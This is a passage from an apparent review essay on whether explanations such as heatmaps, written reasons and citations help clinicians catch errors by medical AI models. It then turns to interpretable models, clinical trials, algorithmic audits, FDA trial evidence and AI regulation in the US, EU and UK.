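Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the most direct test, published in JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that clinicians in 13 US states assessed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

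Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the team had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and another responded to body mass index. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap for the age-based model that highlights the bones instead of the lungs. Low bone density is a sign of age. The team thought these heatmaps were obvious enough that clinicians would stop relying on the predictions.

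Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table gives their accuracy with AI (from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*) and the percentage-point change from 73%.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from clinicians accepting diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have.

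Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Someone who doesn't know this could easily mistake a bright patch over the ribs for a quirk of the display. Training might therefore help, but these results don't show how much.

The participants were younger than average and answered an online survey, so they may have taken less care than they would with real patients. But these faults should have been easier to spot on a heatmap than many real ones, such as a model's reliance on chest drains.

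### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Heatmaps leave the doctor to work out which features in the marked area influenced the model. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names the features it detects. They asked 14 dermatologists to label features, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, in 3,611 dermoscopic images, and trained a network to detect them. The system diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two features of melanoma, which it listed and outlined on the image.

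In the experiment, 116 clinicians had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The last increase could be due to chance. But the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's diagnoses by 18%.

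When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. Because there were only two possible answers, clinicians were right whenever they disagreed with a wrong diagnosis, so their accuracy on these images fell from about 37% to 32%. This change could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors. Clinicians also trusted the system no less when it reported low confidence, with an average trust score of 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

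A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the classifier's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a statistically significant gain. The researchers had improved the classifier and now showed only the explanation it was most confident about, which may have made the explanations easier to use. However, the dermatologists always saw the images without explanations first, so some of the gain could have come from a second look. The average also doesn't show whether they became better at rejecting wrong diagnoses or only at accepting right ones.

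Heatmaps have added little in at least one other specialty. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

### Written reasons and citations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how AI affected people's accuracy when it was right and when it was wrong. They asked 623 members of the public to judge whether moles were melanomas. Each person saw 12 images, 10 of which the AI classified correctly. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts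 images. The table shows the change in accuracy with AI, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. Written explanations gave the best overall accuracy only because the AI was right so often. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, written explanations would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. A model that relies on a shortcut could be that inaccurate at a new hospital.

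Doctors did better in a second experiment, in which 153 primary care physicians named the most likely skin diseases from a photograph. Xu and colleagues report that experienced physicians benefited from AI even when it was wrong. Without AI, however, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore turn few right answers into wrong ones, which makes the result weaker evidence that physicians resist such advice.

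Written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, though the difference was not significant. The physicians' confidence did match their accuracy more closely with the written explanations.

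In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, all with a short description and at least one scan. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.

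But GPT-4's diagnoses were also right more often in the step-by-step group (80%) than in the group with little or no explanation (75%). That difference alone could account for much of the 7.2 points. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same, which would avoid this problem.

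A language model can also cite its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the citations supported them, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

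| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Paying attention to the citations was sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of questions when most raters thought the citations supported its answer and on 66% when they did not. But physicians usually missed a wrong answer if its citation was convincing. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations seemed supportive. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have judged its citations more generously.

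### Why wrong advice gets through

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, can occur even when the advice comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Clinicians could similarly accept wrong advice from a model that works well for months and then begins to fail, perhaps because the hospital has a new scanner.

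A plausible explanation can make the problem worse. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations create trust even in wrong advice. In the experiment with moles, GPT-4V explained predictions that another model had already made. It rarely invented features, but when a prediction was wrong, it interpreted ambiguous features to fit the wrong diagnosis. For example, it described one harmless mole as asymmetrical, and asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma.

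Doctors may not notice that an explanation has influenced them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a study by Prinster and colleagues in which the type of explanation affected how much radiologists relied on the AI, largely without the radiologists realising it. It also cites evidence that clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI advice may still follow it. A hospital therefore can't find out whether explanations protect patients by asking staff if they find them useful.

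Lack of time probably adds to the problem, but there is less evidence for this. An editorial published with the Michigan study warned that time pressure would compound errors caused by automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also links over-reliance in a few studies to time pressure or to very reassuring explanations. But the clinicians in the Michigan study missed the model's bias even though they had no patients waiting, so more time alone may not be enough.

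It may help to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, both physicians and the public did worse if they saw its suggestion first. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind can check the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

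All these experiments used prepared cases or images, and evidence from live care is scarce. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for a randomised trial on hospital wards, focuses by design on what staff do after an alert rather than on explanations. The trial could show whether the alerts help patients, but not whether explanations help staff recognise bad alerts.

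### One patient or a thousand

A wrong criterion produces a pattern of errors across patients, but a doctor sees one patient at a time. In an invented example, a model gives false alarms for 60% of patients over 80 who do not have pneumonia, and for 20% of younger ones. A doctor who sees three of these older patients in a month has a 65% chance of getting at least two false alarms. At the normal 20% rate, the chance would still be about 10%, so the doctor could reasonably attribute the false alarms to chance. An auditor with the records of 100 such patients would find about 60 false alarms instead of 20, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

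An auditor knows the final diagnoses and can sort cases by age, compare their heatmaps and alter a suspected feature. A doctor has to decide before learning the right diagnosis, which may take days. This is why the same explanation can be useful in an audit and nearly useless to a doctor reading a single X-ray. The poor results of heatmaps as automatic error flags also suggest this. For skin images, Chanda and colleagues (2024) similarly consider analyses of the concepts a network has learned across a whole dataset well suited to quality assurance, but unsuitable for helping a doctor with one lesion.

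Doctors, unlike auditors, can examine the patient, so they can reject a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms. They can also reject an extreme dose, as most intensive-care doctors did in the simulated ward. They don't need an explanation to do this, and although it protects that patient, the model's fault remains for the next one.

A hospital could record every case in which a doctor overrules the model and have an auditor look for what those patients have in common. This record would omit every error that a doctor accepted, and clinicians in the Michigan study accepted many of the biased models' errors. The auditor would therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases in which the doctor and the model agreed.

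## Deciding whether to deploy: explanation, clinical trials and the rules

Doctors often fail to notice when a model is faulty, so a hospital needs good evidence about any model before deploying it. Researchers disagree about what that evidence should be. Some would insist on a model whose workings people can understand, some think clinical trials are enough, and others want both trials and an audit of the criteria the model uses.

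### The case for glass-box models

Rudin opposes the use of black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model would do as well. By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. Her argument has four main premises:

1. Mistakes in these decisions can do serious harm, so people must be able to find a model's faults and correct them.
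2. A post hoc explanation can differ from the model it describes, so anyone looking for faults has two things to check instead of one.
3. A readable model has no such gap, and its users can see what it leaves out and allow for that.
4. When the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, readable models are usually about as accurate as complicated ones.

Rudin's main example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The program also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. On data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

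An algorithm found those rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every set of rules would take far too long, but the algorithm's designers proved that it could skip most of them, and the algorithm finished in under a minute. Rudin accepts that readable models often take more computing and expert time to build, but she considers this a smaller burden than deploying a flawed model.

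Medical images are the hardest case for Rudin's position. Neural networks are much better at reading images than simpler models, and a hospital would harm patients by choosing a readable model that missed more cancers. Rudin replies that she would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also thinks developers can build some interpretability into image networks, for example by training them to compare parts of an image with learned examples. But Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues observed in a 2021 article, reprinted in Oakden-Rayner (2022), that someone still has to judge whether the network chose suitable examples.

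Such a ban would also depend on someone looking for an interpretable alternative, and a company selling a black box has little reason to look. Rudin therefore makes a weaker proposal, that companies introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. For models of patient records this seems reasonable, because interpretable models of heart attacks and pneumonia were about as accurate as their competitors. The requirement would not be enough by itself, since the Wuhan rule for COVID-19 was easy to read and still failed at other hospitals.

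Other researchers dispute the second premise. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes one reply, that the ideal gas law also simplifies reality but still helps people understand how gases behave. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. The experiments with clinicians give that claim only limited support. Approximate explanations are more useful to auditors, who can test them, than to doctors.

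### The case for relying on clinical trials

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex John London draws on this feature of medicine to argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. His argument, which *“Just” accuracy?* summarises before criticising it, can be set out in four steps:

1. Medical knowledge is incomplete, so doctors often can't explain why a treatment works.
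2. They use the treatment anyway if good studies show that it does.
3. Models should have to meet the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.
4. A hospital may therefore use a model that nobody can explain, provided that careful studies have shown it to be accurate at the task in question.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls the third step a consistency argument. Medical history supports it to some extent, because convincing explanations have misled doctors. For example, surgeons treated breast cancer with extensive operations because they thought removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that this theory was wrong.

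Ghassemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that an explanation of one patient's result can describe what the model did but can't show that the result was justified. The doctor has to judge that, and people tend to assume that the model used whatever feature they would have used themselves. Developers also rarely test how accurate the explanations are. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather see models rigorously validated in many different populations, with randomised trials as the standard, and they urge regulators to be cautious about requiring explanations.

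Liu and colleagues point out a serious weakness in the comparison with drugs. A drug has the same chemical structure for every patient, while a model's behaviour can change with any variation in its inputs, including medically irrelevant ones such as those caused by a new scanner. A successful trial of a model at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform at another than a drug trial would be. Cinà and colleagues think X-ray machines are a better comparison than drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate them, because someone has to know how they can go wrong.

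Supporters of trials can reply that hospitals should repeat the validation locally and use a model only for the decision it was tested on. On this view, the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk was accurate about patients receiving the usual care. Using it to choose whom to send home would have been the mistake, and a trial of that decision could have exposed the problem.

A hypothetical trial that randomly assigned 4,000 pneumonia patients to usual care or to a model might still not reveal that the model sends some asthmatic patients home too early.

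| | Deaths with the model | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Other patients | 195 of 1,900 | 195 of 1,900 |
| All patients | 210 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 |

The overall difference of 10 deaths could easily be due to chance. The difference among asthmatic patients probably isn't, but the researchers would see it only if they compared those patients separately. If they checked 20 subgroups without a particular reason, they could expect about one difference that large by chance. Someone who had read the model's asthma curve beforehand would have known which subgroup to check, and could have corrected the model before those patients died.

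### Trials and audits together

Ghassemi and colleagues call explanation methods "incredibly useful" for troubleshooting models and auditing systems. One of their examples is a skin-cancer network whose heatmaps showed that it gave more weight to surgeons' ink marks than to the lesions. But they reject using an explanation to justify a decision about one patient, and say that the right audience for explanations is developers, auditors and regulators, not doctors or patients.

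Cinà and colleagues argue that explanation has value even where validation is thorough. They accept that trials are necessary, but note that trials often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. Explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial, and can suggest which patient characteristics researchers should balance between the trial groups. Cinà and colleagues therefore see no need to choose between explanation and trials. They think the need for explanation depends on how the software is used. A model that predicts complications may need an explanation, while software that speeds up the reconstruction of scans may not.

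They also disagree with Ghassemi and colleagues about explanations for single patients, at least for models of patient records. When an explanation highlights a patch on a scan, the doctor has to guess what the model used there. If an explanation names the patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what it refers to and can compare it with other evidence.

The main objection to requiring an audit is that explanations can be wrong, so a clean result may falsely reassure a hospital. Cinà and colleagues reply that every technology can fail, and that nobody gives up significance testing because researchers often misuse p-values. Testing each suspected feature, as in the four-step audit, deals with false alarms but not with criteria the model uses that the explanation missed. The savings from screening models before trials are also uncertain, because Cinà and colleagues infer them from the cost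 and low success rate of drug trials.

Fairness is another reason to want more than accuracy. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when a model helps to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient refused an intensive-care bed might reasonably want to know whether their age counted against them, however accurate the model is on average. An unfaithful explanation could not reliably tell them, so fairness is also a reason to test explanations as well as provide them.

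### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues turned these ideas into a five-stage procedure, which they adapted from a general method for auditing AI. The procedure divides the work between the developer and the hospital.

| Stage | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the intended use and expected benefits | Checks that its own use matches, and decides what the model should improve |
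| Mapping | Lists known risks, including gaps in the training data | Maps the steps before and after the model, and lists unusual patients and inputs |
| Collecting materials | Describes the training and test data | Describes the data from its own patients |
| Testing | Examines errors and subgroups, and tries difficult or altered inputs | Does the same, with altered inputs if it has the necessary access |
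| Reflection | Retrains the model, changes its threshold or narrows its intended use | Adds human checks, limits the model's use or withdraws it |

During mapping, the auditors rank the risks using failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from engineering. In an audit of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays, the auditor scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. A severity of 4 meant that the failure could injure or kill someone, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. These scores help auditors decide what to investigate first, but Liu and colleagues warn against using them to measure a model's safety.

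Testing begins by examining the model's mistakes. In the hip-fracture audit, many errors involved patients with abnormal bones or joints, such as those with Paget's disease. The auditor then had all such hips in the test data labelled and found that the model misclassified half of them, compared with 2.5% of hips overall. One possible remedy was to stop using the model for these patients. This works only if staff can identify them before the model analyses the X-ray, and Liu and colleagues caution that such limits could leave some groups with worse care.

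Heatmaps and lists of important inputs are tools for this search for patterns among the errors. Liu and colleagues consider such exploratory tools very useful for this purpose but weak evidence of risk by themselves. A pattern found this way, or in a subgroup chosen in advance, still needs confirmation in a large enough sample. The four-step audit of decision criteria fits within the last two stages, but it also examines what the model relies on when it is right.

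A hospital can do most of this work without the model's code. Liu and colleagues think it can get most of the benefit by submitting its own cases and recording the outputs, and that developers should make this possible. Confirmed diagnoses may be harder to obtain because hospitals don't routinely establish them for every patient. Reports of harm and staff feedback can partly make up for missing diagnoses.

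The hospital can also agree a minimum level of performance with the developer in advance, and stop using the model at once if performance falls below it. Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audit. Auditing takes medical, statistical and computing skills that medical schools do not teach together, and few clinicians have suitable training.

### How many devices have trials behind them

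Trials can be enough only if somebody runs them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) is a review that searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
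| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial enrols patients and then follows their outcomes. Most of the studies (62%) were observational, meaning researchers did not assign patients to care with or without the device.

The search covered the US trial registry and PubMed, a database of medical papers, so it could have missed trials registered only in other countries. But even if ten times as many devices had been evaluated on patient outcomes, they would make up only 2% of the total. Some devices, such as those that only make scans faster, may not need such a trial. Even so, a hospital can't assume that an authorised device has been shown to help patients.

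Lunde attributes the shortage partly to financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals. Another cause is the FDA's usual route to clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA clearance often makes it easier to sell a device in other countries, including poorer ones where nobody has tested it on local patients.

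### United States: a basis that clinicians can review

Explanation enters US rules mainly through the question of which software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is generally exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It uses medical information such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
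3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Networks that analyse X-rays or photographs of skin lesions do not meet the first condition, so they remain devices whatever explanations come with them. The fourth condition mostly concerns software that works from patient records.

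The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth condition, developers state who the software is for and which inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it arrives at recommendations, what data they built it on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should point out missing or unexpected values. The FDA also says it helps a professional to see how the software's logic applied to that patient. This advice applies even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret.

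Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the condition, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis and that urgency makes people more prone to automation bias. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software would be a regulated device if it predicted an event within 24 hours. A sepsis alarm would probably be one too. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many healthcare settings.

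In this part of US policy, the FDA therefore asks developers for information for users, not evidence about a model's criteria. A list of inputs could show a doctor that a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders, but not how much the model depends on them, and the FDA does not ask developers to find out by changing inputs one at a time. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't set out what evidence a developer must provide if the software counts as a device.

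### European Union: transparency duties and technical files

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

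These are duties to inform users. The technical file that developers must prepare for assessors comes closer to showing what a model bases its decisions on, because it has to describe the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. An assessor could use this to ask why a triage model predicts past admissions instead of medical need. But the Act does not require developers to go beyond this description and test what the finished model relies on.

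Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI system's role. It applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, and not to medical devices in general. Rudin had complained that the EU's earlier data-protection law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The AI Act requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful", which still leaves it unclear whether they must be faithful to the model.

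Under the 2024 text, the rules were to apply to the listed uses, including triage, from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### United Kingdom: recommendations and trial runs

The UK is still working out its rules. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September by the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator, recommends a new framework with three themes: regulation throughout a product's life, shared responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency.

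The two doctors who chaired the commission call in their foreword for evidence of a technology's benefits, safety and wider consequences. A developer could supply all of that without showing which criteria a model uses. The chairs also report that the public wants human oversight and clear accountability. The recommendations do not themselves place duties on developers, so the detailed rules will determine whether the UK asks for evidence about criteria or only for information.

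The MHRA has also examined explainability in the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to test ways of regulating AI devices. These tests could show what evidence developers can realistically provide about a model's criteria, but developers do not generally have to take part in order to sell a device.
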